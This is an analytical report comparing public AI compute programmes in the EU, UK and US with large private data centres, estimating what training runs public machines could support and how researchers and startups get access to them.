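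How much computing time €2 billion will buy depends on the bidders' prices. If they charged only the cost of building a site like Abilene, the money would pay for five years' use of about 74,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the minimum first-phase total of 220,000. At a large site, public users would have the equivalent of fewer than 15,000, less than JUPITER has today. Charges for electricity, staff and profit would lower these rough estimates, though cheaper chips in 2028 would raise them.

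EuroHPC JU plans to take half of that time at medium sites, and 40% at large ones, as ready-made services rather than for building models. These services, such as translation or access to models the operator has already installed, are mainly for public bodies and small firms. If a public user wants to train a very large model, the operator should provide a single undivided block of chips, but only on a "best-efforts basis".

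At full scale, the seven sites must have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents between them, about 40% of what Colossus 2 has now, but they could be larger. The EU can contribute at most 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment, so it would pay its full €5 billion only if the consortia spent about €29 billion. At Abilene's prices for servers and networking, that would buy 1.6 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Colossus 2 has. The sites' minimum power supplies total 930 megawatts, which would be enough to run about 1.15 million at Abilene's efficiency.

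If everything goes well, seven European sites might together match, around 2029, what one American company already has in Memphis. Most of the European capacity would serve commercial customers. This could still help startups that want to rent chips in Europe, but renting is different from getting free or subsidised time.

A data centre in Portugal illustrates the difference in speed between private and public projects. Portugal is bidding to host a gigafactory at Sines, with up to €200 million of public money for computing time, which EuroHPC JU would match, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). Sines already has a private data centre, where the cloud company Nscale supplies Microsoft. Epoch AI expects that site to reach 470,000 H100-equivalents by September 2027. That would be nearly five times the full-scale minimum for a large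 gigafactory, and the site would probably reach it a year before any gigafactory opens.

#### The timetable and the bids

The gigafactory call has slipped several times. TelcoTitans' *EC's AI Gigafactory timetable is already slipping* reported that the European Commission had first aimed to open it by the end of 2025. It opened in July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. EuroHPC JU has since moved the deadline to 3 December for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium sites. The later date is to give governments time to complete their budget procedures and commit their share, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Everyone who had already bid had to resubmit.

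EuroHPC JU said in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) that it would choose the winners in early 2027 and that they should begin operating within 18 months. The new deadline makes early 2027 look optimistic for the medium sites.

Early interest was strong but non-binding. BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025) reported proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. EuroHPC JU's page for the call gives no number of formal bids. Haeck (2026), in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*, named Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain as the countries backing plans for the largest sites, which would mean five contenders for three places. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reported that Nokia, Telia, Nscale and two other firms have formed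 a consortium. The Spanish group includes Telefónica and Santander, and in September Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described it as far from meeting the EU's deadlines.

#### The AI Factories

The AI Factories are smaller but their funding is more dependable. The EU can pay up to half the cost of buying and running a factory's supercomputer, according to the Council of the EU's *Boosting AI with supercomputers*. LUMI's successor and Alice Recoque in France, which EuroHPC JU describes as Europe's second exascale system, should both start in 2027.

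If the largest factories each get the 25,000 AI processors that the EuroHPC programme has described, and these are Blackwell chips, each factory would have about 62,000 H100-equivalents. That is 4% of Colossus 2's compute, compared with 1.6% for JUPITER. It is not far below the 75,000 that EuroHPC JU requires of a medium gigafactory at full scale.

### The United Kingdom

In the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), Britain's science and technology ministry, DSIT, committed over £1 billion to raise AIRR's capacity from 21 AI exaFLOP/s in 2025 to 420 by 2030. Using Isambard-AI's rating, which counts 8-bit operations with sparsity, 420 AI exaFLOP/s is about 106,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of Colossus 2's current capacity, and it would be spread over several machines.

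The budget looks tight. Britain would need about 100,000 more H100-equivalents, so £1 billion allows about £10,000, or roughly $13,000, for each. Servers and networking at Abilene cost about $21,000 per H100-equivalent, excluding buildings. Prices would have to fall by more than a third, which is plausible because DSIT plans to spend much of the money late and expects annual investment to pass £300 million in 2029. Waiting should buy more compute per pound, but researchers would have far less of it in the meantime.

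The biggest planned addition is a £750 million supercomputer due to go live in 2030. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026), an account from the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, reports that it will contain a mix of chips and that £400 million of its budget is for specialised ones, including a £150 million commitment to buy new chips for inference. Chips designed for running models may be poor at training them, so the machine could add a lot to AIRR's total speed but less to the size of model that a British university could train.

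The government has also committed up to £750 million to a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which DSIT expects to come online in 2027. Although the sums match, this is a separate project. The Edinburgh machine replaces an older system for scientific simulation, but it will also run AI work.

DSIT also plans to rent cloud computing for AIRR, mainly for inference and jobs that do not need thousands of closely linked chips. Renting is quick and flexible, but the capacity lasts only as long as the contract. If DSIT counts rented chips towards the 420 exaFLOP/s target, Britain could reach it and then fall below it if DSIT does not renew the contracts.

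Some of the British money has already produced a machine. Hazell reports that Cambridge has launched its upgrade to Dawn, under the name Zenith.

### Growth rates

A twentyfold increase in five years means doubling every 14 months. Epoch AI finds that the largest private site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace it would grow about 380-fold in five years.

In the table, the EU row assumes that a gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents is running in 2029, four years after JUPITER.

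| | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest private site, Epoch AI's central estimate | 3.3 times | 7 months | about 380 times |
| Largest private site, low end of Epoch AI's range | 2.3 times | 10 months | 64 times |
| UK AIRR, if it meets its target | 1.8 times | 14 months | 20 times |
| Largest EU-backed site | 1.4 times | 23 months | 6 times |

The 380-fold figure should not be read as a forecast, because it extrapolates a trend that Epoch AI fitted to ten observations from less than two years. Starting from New Carlisle in June 2025, the trend would lead to a single site with 114 million H100-equivalents in mid-2030. At Abilene's cost and efficiency, that site would cost $3.5 trillion and need about 92 gigawatts, fifteen times the AI data-centre capacity that DSIT expects Britain to need by then. Better chips would reduce both numbers, but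 a shortage of power or finance would almost certainly break the trend before any site reached that size.

Private growth could slow sharply and still outpace the British plan. AIRR's twentyfold increase would keep pace with the growth of the largest private site since June 2025 only if the largest site in 2030 had no more than 6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million by January 2028. If the largest private site at the end of 2030 were 65% bigger than that, AIRR would be further behind than when DSIT announced the plan.

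The gap could narrow for a while in 2027. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of that year, and several European machines should arrive before then. Epoch AI projects 2 million H100-equivalents at a Google site in October 2027 and 3.5 million at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, a month later. It considers delays to such projects more likely than early completion.

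Funding problems could cause some of those delays. Hyperion would cost about $115 billion at Abilene's cost per H100-equivalent, so Meta needs either much cheaper hardware or a lot of money. But if investors lost confidence, the gigafactories would also suffer, because they depend on private money for about two thirds of their budget. AIRR and the AI Factories are better protected because they rely mostly on government funding.

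### Budgets against the cost of one site

The table shows public budgets as percentages of Abilene's estimated cost of $31.2 billion, converting euros at $1.15 and pounds at about $1.30. Some of these budgets pay for staff or computing time, so the percentages compare money rather than chips.

| Public commitment | Amount | Status in December 2026 | Share of Abilene's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR task force plan | $2.6 billion over six years | Proposed in 2023 | 8% |
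| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million over five years | Awarded | 0.1% |
| NSF regional hubs | about $100 million | Awards pending | 0.3% |
| EU gigafactories, first phase | €2 billion, half of it national | Committed, payable once sites open | 7% |
| EU gigafactories, second phase | up to €8 billion, half of it national | Depends on future budgets | 29% |
| UK AIRR expansion | over £1 billion to 2030 | Committed, mostly still to spend | 4% |
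| UK supercomputer in Edinburgh | up to £750 million | Committed, due in 2027 | 3% |

Even the headline figure of €30 billion for all seven gigafactories, two thirds of it private money, is only about 10% more than the cost of Abilene. Abilene is one of many sites, and DSIT's roadmap puts the large cloud companies' commitments for 2025 alone at over $300 billion. The British government's whole compute budget to 2030, up to £2 billion, is less than 1% of that.

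Such comparisons are a poor measure of whether the public money is well spent. If AIRR does grow twentyfold, it can support twenty times as much of its current kind of work, however large Hyperion becomes. But the budgets are far too small for any of the three governments to keep a public developer at the frontier.

### Chip generations, retirements and running costs

The computing capacity of a site depends on the type of chip as well as the number. BeBeez reported that the Commission originally planned three to five gigafactories with 100,000 AI chips each. When the Commission announced the idea in February 2025, the largest private site had about 200,000 H100-equivalents. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100s would have had half that capacity, while one with 100,000 Blackwell chips would have exceeded it. EuroHPC JU now sets the minimum for a large site in H100-equivalents, so 40,000 Blackwell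 chips would be enough. But it rewards bidders who offer the newest hardware, and it sets no upper limit on size.

How much hardware Britain needs to meet its target of 420 exaflops depends on the numerical precision officials use to rate a machine's speed. If they rated a future machine by its 4-bit speed, about 53,000 H100-equivalents would be enough, half as many as at the precision used to rate Isambard-AI.

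Governments also tend to publicise new machines more than the retirement of old ones. DSIT wrote in July 2025 that most of Britain's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months, so part of the new spending only replaces what researchers are losing. Isambard-AI will be five years old in 2030. In Europe, public payments for a gigafactory that opens in late 2028 would run until 2033, when its first chips could be as dated as Leonardo's are now.

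Supercomputers also have yearly electricity and staff costs, which each programme divides differently. The EU shares running costs at its AI Factories. At a gigafactory, the consortium pays them and has to recover the money from customers, including the governments that buy computing time. Universities and their partners cover electricity and hardware maintenance at the American hubs, and NSF asks applicants to show that their machines will be available for the full five years of the award.

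## What models the public machines could train

A team with exclusive use of JUPITER could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months. Anthropic used less compute than that for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. At least one public machine could therefore match the size of the training runs behind some frontier models, even though Colossus 2 has sixty times as much hardware. It is much less clear that a university could produce such a model, because the final training run uses only a small part of a frontier developer's compute.

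### How long a run takes

The length of a run depends on its size and on the useful speed of the machine:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

The total FLOP needed to train a language model is about six times the number of parameters it uses for each token (a word or part of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model that uses 500 billion parameters per token on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP.

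The examples below assume a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, roughly an H100's 16-bit speed, and 40% utilisation, which is a good result on thousands of chips.

Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, so its useful speed is 5,448 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 4.6 × 10^7 seconds, or about 530 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 53 days, and one the size of GPT-4's would take about 106 days.

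The table uses the same assumptions for other machines. Its last column gives the largest run each could finish in nine months, because Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for longer than that.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Largest run in nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vista (largest on NAIRR's January list) | 608 | 480 days | 13 years | 6 × 10^24 |
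| MareNostrum 5 | 4,480 | 65 days | 650 days | 4 × 10^25 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 53 days | 530 days | 5 × 10^25 |
| Horizon | 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 9 × 10^25 |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 12 days | 120 days | 2 × 10^26 |
| Largest AI Factories (planned) | 62,000 | 5 days | 47 days | 6 × 10^26 |
| Large gigafactory (full-scale minimum) | 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9 × 10^26 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 5 hours | 2 days | 1.4 × 10^28 |

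These times hold only if a single user has the whole machine continuously until the run ends. If half of JUPITER's chips were running simulations, the 120-day run would take 240 days.

The times also depend on how the developer trains. Using 8-bit numbers could halve them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, could lengthen them considerably. It usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and it uses chips less efficiently because the model spends much of the time generating answers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilisation for pretraining on a chip with slower connections than the H100. For reinforcement learning, it gives 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. If half the operations in a 10^26 run were reinforcement learning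 at 10% utilisation, JUPITER would need about 300 days.

### How much compute Anthropic's models used

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gave figures on how well Anthropic's models had learned to predict text since 2023 and disclosed some information about training compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms.

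If the figure leaves out reinforcement learning, it omits training that can improve a model a great deal without changing its pretraining results. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, gives the example of three Sonnet models from 2024 and 2025. Their pretraining scores were almost identical, but their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability rose from 130 to 140.5, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

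The totals apparently cover the later stages of training too. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish clarified this on X. The totals still include only the compute that went into each model, not the experiments that came before.

"Most" also allows for exceptions among the largest models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the statement, and he thought this probable for Opus 5.5 as well. Nesov's estimates suggest that Anthropic would still need at least 10^26 FLOP to reproduce the first Fable 5 model with its newest methods, and about 1.5 × 10^27 for the larger model it plans to start pretraining in January 2027. JUPITER would need five years for a run of the latter size. These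 are an outsider's guesses, but they show that the disclosure doesn't put Anthropic's best model within reach of a public machine.

Still, outsiders had clearly overestimated how much compute some frontier models need. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, but halved the estimate to 25,000 after the disclosure. That is almost exactly the size of JUPITER. Willison (2025) had earlier recorded a statement from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The company said then that future models would be much bigger, but most of the models it released in 2026 were still below 10^26 FLOP.

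According to 机器之心, Kaplan goes further and thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even without slowing its own research. This is probably the best argument that public machines are closer to the frontier than their size suggests. JUPITER can already complete a run of that size within nine months, and the largest AI Factories should be able to do it in seven weeks. If Kaplan is right, the size of the final run may no longer be what keeps public developers from the frontier.

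### Falling compute requirements

A given level of capability also takes less compute each year. To measure how much less, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to put models from different years on one scale. Individual benchmarks are bad for this, since an old model may score zero on a new test and a new model may get everything right on an old one. Their method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

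score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

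According to Epoch AI, the researchers then combined these capability measures with data on training compute to separate the effect of larger runs from that of better software. They estimated that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability.

At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in December 2025 would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. JUPITER could do that in 20 days and Isambard-AI in about 90. Colossus 2 is 61 times the size of JUPITER, so with compute requirements falling sixfold each year, JUPITER would be about 2.3 years behind it. Isambard-AI would be 3.1 years behind.

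But private developers can use the better methods too. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute everyone needs to reach a given level of capability, so a public machine can train a model that matches the frontier of a few years ago without getting any closer to the current frontier. Such a model could be very useful to a startup whose product needs a good model but not the best one, or to a researcher studying a capability that was new in 2024.

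Rapid progress also makes very long runs a poor choice. Suppose a team wants to train a model on Isambard-AI that would take 530 days with current methods. If it waits 195 days while methods improve at the sixfold annual rate, the run will take only 204 days, and the team will finish more than four months earlier than if it had started immediately. On the same hardware, the team would finish sooner by waiting whenever a run would take longer than 1/ln 6 years, or about 204 days. This limit is somewhat shorter than Epoch AI's nine months, but the 530-day run exceeds both.

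All of this assumes that the public team can get the improved methods. The sixfold estimate comes from frontier models, whose developers may know things that others don't. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from public knowledge alone. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

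If those two gains multiply, public methods and data became about 44 times as efficient in six years, a little less than doubling each year. A sixfold gain each year would have made them more than 46,000 times as efficient. Secret methods may not explain the whole difference, since Patel and Han covered only pretraining and used runs of at most 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could complete in about seven hours. But a university that relies on published work should probably not plan on a sixfold gain every year.

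The small scale of those tests may be an important part of the explanation. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) writes that many innovations help little or even do harm in small runs and become more valuable as runs grow. Davidson's invented example is a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A public team that did a large run could benefit from such a design but might never discover it through small experiments.

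The sixfold figure reduces a model's abilities to one number, and Epoch AI notes that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks without improving them generally. A cheaper model that matches an older one on tests may therefore be worse at work the tests don't cover.

### The compute behind the final run

According to 机器之心, Kaplan also wrote that compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research. This can be true even when final runs are small, because developers spend large amounts of compute on experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

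Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research compute went into final runs. For OpenAI they used an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. The other two, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. For each of these, Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP behind its released models, converted this to dollars using assumed utilisation and prices of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour, and divided the result by the disclosed spending.

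Spending on rented chips is roughly proportional to machine time, so the same shares indicate roughly how long JUPITER would need to develop a 10^26 FLOP model, including experiments.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs | JUPITER time at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 3.4 years |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 2.7 years |
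| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 1.5 years |

MiniMax's share is the least certain because about 40% of its estimated training compute went into one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, its share would be about 12%, though this is a lower bound. For all three companies, research compute also includes basic research and models they never released. A startup that wanted only one good model could skip a lot of this work, so the last column overstates what it would need.

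Denain and Wu consider how much experimentation a follower can skip. A company behind the frontier can read papers, pick up rumours, study how the leading models behave, or concentrate on something it knows to be possible. It can also train on the output of a leading model, which is called distillation. MiniMax's higher share fits this account, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai, which is also behind the frontier, has a share close to OpenAI's. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error margins, so they don't settle how much experimentation followers can avoid.

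Frontier developers also have to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research, including training, whereas research had taken the larger share in 2024. For Anthropic, Epoch AI draws on press reports of about $4.1 billion for research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion for inference. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, most of it for research and less than a third for serving customers. Neither company seems to use most of its compute for inference, though most of the world's AI compute may be used that way, as Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024.

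Such figures come mostly from share-sale documents and leaks. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed that developers regularly publish how they allocate compute, which would make the comparison with public programmes much easier.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If half of that went to research, it would be about 870,000. If final training runs still took 9.6% of the research half, as in 2024, they would have used about 84,000, leaving nearly 790,000 for experiments and other research. JUPITER has more than a quarter of the compute estimated for final runs, but only about a seventieth of OpenAI's total. A comparison based on final runs alone therefore overstates the size of public machines relative to OpenAI's total compute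 by a factor of about twenty.

Anthropic was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the same date. Using all of that capacity, it could complete a 10^26 run in two and a half days. Renting chips for the run at Denain and Wu's prices would cost about $100–210 million, or 1–2.5% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026. The company's spending has kept growing. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts its compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

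### Why efficient methods may stay secret

Public programmes can't afford as many experiments as the companies can. This would matter less if the companies published what they learned, but they have good commercial reasons not to. A developer may run hundreds of expensive experiments to find an efficient method, which its competitors could copy very cheaply if it were published. The reason to hide a method is stronger the cheaper it makes training, because more rivals could then use it.

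METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some direct evidence. METR, an independent evaluator, had privileged access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". There may also be safety reasons for withholding such information, but either way a university hoping to catch up can't see it.

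Secrecy is never complete, and ideas do spread by the routes that Denain and Wu list. But some of those routes would not suit a public programme. Large-scale distillation against a developer's wishes, for example, would be hard to defend in a project that runs on a government's machine.

A public team could try to rediscover the methods itself, but it would need compute for experiments. If techniques could be judged only in runs of 10^24 FLOP and the team had a hundred to test, the tests would use 10^26 FLOP in total, as much as the final run. They would take another 120 days on JUPITER or 530 on Isambard-AI, compared with two days on Colossus 2.

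Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model, taken from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress depends on both people and experiments:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The half of OpenAI's compute used for research was about 36 times the size of JUPITER. A team with all of JUPITER and as many researchers of the same quality would make progress about a fifth as fast as OpenAI, since 36^0.45 is about 5. The model's exponents are assumptions, and a narrow project could do better by choosing a question the companies neglect. Still, the model suggests that a compute disadvantage slows research by much less than the ratio of chips, provided the team can match the developer's staff, which few universities could.

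### What a public team would need besides chips

The training-time formula is good evidence of which training runs are physically possible. By its estimate, a 10^26-operation run is impossible on Vista, unwise on Isambard-AI and possible on JUPITER. But the formula counts only operations, not what the model learns from them, so it gives the same training time for a badly prepared run as for a good one.

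Data is probably the most important omission. In Patel and Han's tests, better data contributed more than three times as much to efficiency as better recipes did. Reinforcement learning also needs environments, sets of practice tasks with a way to score the results. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of them and that a mistake in even one can teach a model bad habits. Building and checking environments requires skilled people more than chips, and a grant of supercomputer time does not pay for those people.

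The team would also need compute after training. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that raising the limit on how much compute leading models could use for a task changed both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A university that used its entire grant on training might end up with a strong model and too little compute to measure its capability, let alone offer it to other people.

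Finally, the team would need an allocation of time on the machine. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, a third of JUPITER's annual capacity, and Jülich would have to suspend its other AI projects and scientific simulations for four months. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 7 million chip-hours, or 12 days of the whole machine, which is a much more realistic request.

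## Who gets time on the public machines, and how much

A startup can request at most 2.4 million GPU-hours (hours on a single AI chip) through the EU's standard access routes. The limit in Britain's 2026 open call was 1.4 million. Both are far below the 69 million GPU-hours that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take on JUPITER, and most access routes have much lower limits.

The table assumes H100-class chips at 40% utilisation, so one GPU-hour provides about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. An A100-hour provides about a third of that.

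| Route | Mainly for | GPU-hours per project | FLOP | Awards needed to equal 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, Nvidia cloud time | US researchers | at least 23,000 | 3 × 10^22 | 3,000 |
| EU Playground | startups new to supercomputers | 5,000 | 7 × 10^21 | 14,000 |
| EU Fast Lane | startups with some experience | up to 50,000 | 7 × 10^22 | 1,400 |
| EU Large Scale | startups with large projects | up to 2.4 million | 3.5 × 10^24 | 29 |
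| UK Gateway | first-time users | up to 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 7,000 |
| UK Rapid Access | small and medium-sized firms | up to 20,000 | 3 × 10^22 | 3,500 |
| UK open call, 2026 | researchers and firms | up to 1.4 million | 2 × 10^24 | 50 |
| UK Sovereign AI | selected startups | up to 1 million | 1.4 × 10^24 | 69 |

### The American pilot

NAIRR accepts requests from US universities, non-profit organisations and public bodies. Startups and small businesses qualify only if they have a federal grant, according to *NAIRR Program*, a call for proposals from Argonne National Laboratory's computing centre (ALCF). Michael and Middelkoop (2025) add in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* that other commercial organisations may be eligible in some cases. But research projects must share their results openly, so NAIRR is a poor fit for a startup that wants to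 train a model and keep it private.

A full-size request is at most three pages long. At least two reviewers read it in a monthly round, and a committee with a representative from every supplier then matches the successful projects to machines. Applicants should hear within three months, and getting onto the machine takes another one to three weeks. NAIRR also offers a smaller starter award of up to three months on one machine, which takes two weeks to approve. It does not pay for staff or other research costs.

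The first call closed in March 2024 with more than 150 requests (Antypas, 2024, *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)*). That May, NSF and the Energy Department announced the first 35 projects. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, said that reviewers had approved of 50 projects but that the pilot lacked the resources to support them all (FedScoop, *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*).

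By April 2025, NAIRR had received over 600 requests and approved 350 projects (Antypas 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*). NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students by early 2026, and in September NSF put the total at over 800 research projects. Allen and Taufer's figure of about 900 includes educators.

The ratio of approvals to requests therefore rose from less than a quarter in the first call to about 58% a year later, and some of the 600 requests were presumably still under review. This doesn't show that the shortage had eased, because the matching committee can reduce the amount of time a project gets. A project that asked for 50,000 hours and received 10,000 would still count as one approval. According to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, if a good proposal needs more than its chosen machine has left, the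 project moves to another that can meet the need "to the extent possible".

#### What one project receives

Award sizes vary a lot. Antypas reports that the largest awards relied on companies and the Energy Department. The department also invited researchers to compete for time on its biggest supercomputers through a separate programme, INCITE, according to DOE's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*.

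NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* reports that one of the smaller awards, 5,000 hours on a machine in Texas, went to a project led by David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. The award amounts to about 2 × 10^21 FLOP if these are hours on single A100 chips, or four times that if they are hours on four-chip nodes (individual servers in a cluster).

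Nvidia's contribution is a good example of a mid-sized award. It gives a project at least four of the company's DGX nodes for at least a month, according to AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*, a summary of a post by Nvidia. A DGX node normally holds eight chips. If they are H100s running at 40% utilisation, the project gets:

32 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP

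An allocation of about 3 × 10^22 operations, or one three-thousandth of a training run of 10^26 operations, would be enough to train a model with 5 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. Bruch (2024) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center received a grant to support a dedicated system for each research group, so a team does not have to queue behind other users.

FedTech (2024) reported that Nvidia first offered NAIRR about 1,000 node-months, as part of a contribution worth around $30 million. At four node-months each, that would supply at most 250 projects. A single project using all 1,000 would have about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the compute used to train GPT-4. New applicants can't count on getting any of Nvidia's offer. Michael and Middelkoop listed Nvidia's cloud as "on pause" in September 2025, along with Amazon's and Google's, and slides from the NAIRR Pilot still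 did so in 2026. Another cloud company, Voltage Park, gave NAIRR a million H100-hours, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). That is enough for about 43 awards of four node-months each.

On the federal machines, a project's share can be very small. In June 2025, 30 NAIRR projects had time on Bridges-2, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC), which runs it. Michael and Middelkoop list the machine's AI chips as 80 H100s and 264 V100s, which are two generations older. Even if the 30 projects had split all these chips equally, with no other users, each would have had about three H100s and nine V100s. PSC also assigned each project a specialist, who may help a beginner more than extra chips would.

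Researchers also tend to divide their allocations among many experiments. Michael and Middelkoop's example of an excellent request is for 50,000 GPU-hours and 25,000 hours on another type of AI chip, for about 200 training runs. That averages 250 GPU-hours a run, or about ten days on a single GPU. Another of their examples is a class of 150 students who need 20 GPU-hours each for a final project.

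### The European routes

The EU's terms are much better for startups. Small and medium-sized AI companies pay nothing for innovation projects, and they don't need another public grant to qualify. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list over 40 eligible countries, including non-EU countries such as Switzerland, Israel and the UK. Larger companies pay for what they use, according to LUMI.

Companies can choose between three routes, depending on how much time they need:

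- Playground is for beginners. There is no competition for places, and EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) promises a decision within two working days, in the order that requests arrive. IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025) gives the allocation as 5,000 GPU-hours over one to three months.
- Fast Lane offers 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours, also for up to three months. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* gives an approval time of four working days.
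- Large Scale is for projects that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours, for at most a year, as EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* explains. Experts judge the proposals on innovation and impact. IT4I gives the upper limit of 2.4 million hours, with two deadlines a month and a decision about two weeks after each.

These waiting times are short enough for a startup to plan around, though NAIRR's three-month wait could take up much of the time a young company has before its money runs out.

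EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) allows up to 30% of the EU's share of computing time to go to these industrial routes, and up to 25% to a separate route for AI in science. Both limits are maximums, so they don't guarantee companies any time. They also exclude the time that belongs to the countries hosting the machines. If the EU controls half of JUPITER's time, in line with its share of the running costs, and 30% of that goes to industry, companies would have the equivalent of about 3,600 chips, or 32 million GPU-hours a year. That would cover 13 Large Scale awards at the maximum size or 630 Fast Lane awards.

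Academics wait longer for big allocations. *High-Performance Computing*, the EuroHPC presentation from March 2026, gives review times of one month for AI projects in science, four months for regular access and six for "extreme scale" access. Extreme-scale allocations are limited to 3 million node-hours, according to IT4I. With four chips to a node on JUPITER, that would be 12 million GPU-hours, more than the 7 million needed for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. So the rules seem to allow an academic team to request enough time to train a model with half the training compute of GPT-4.

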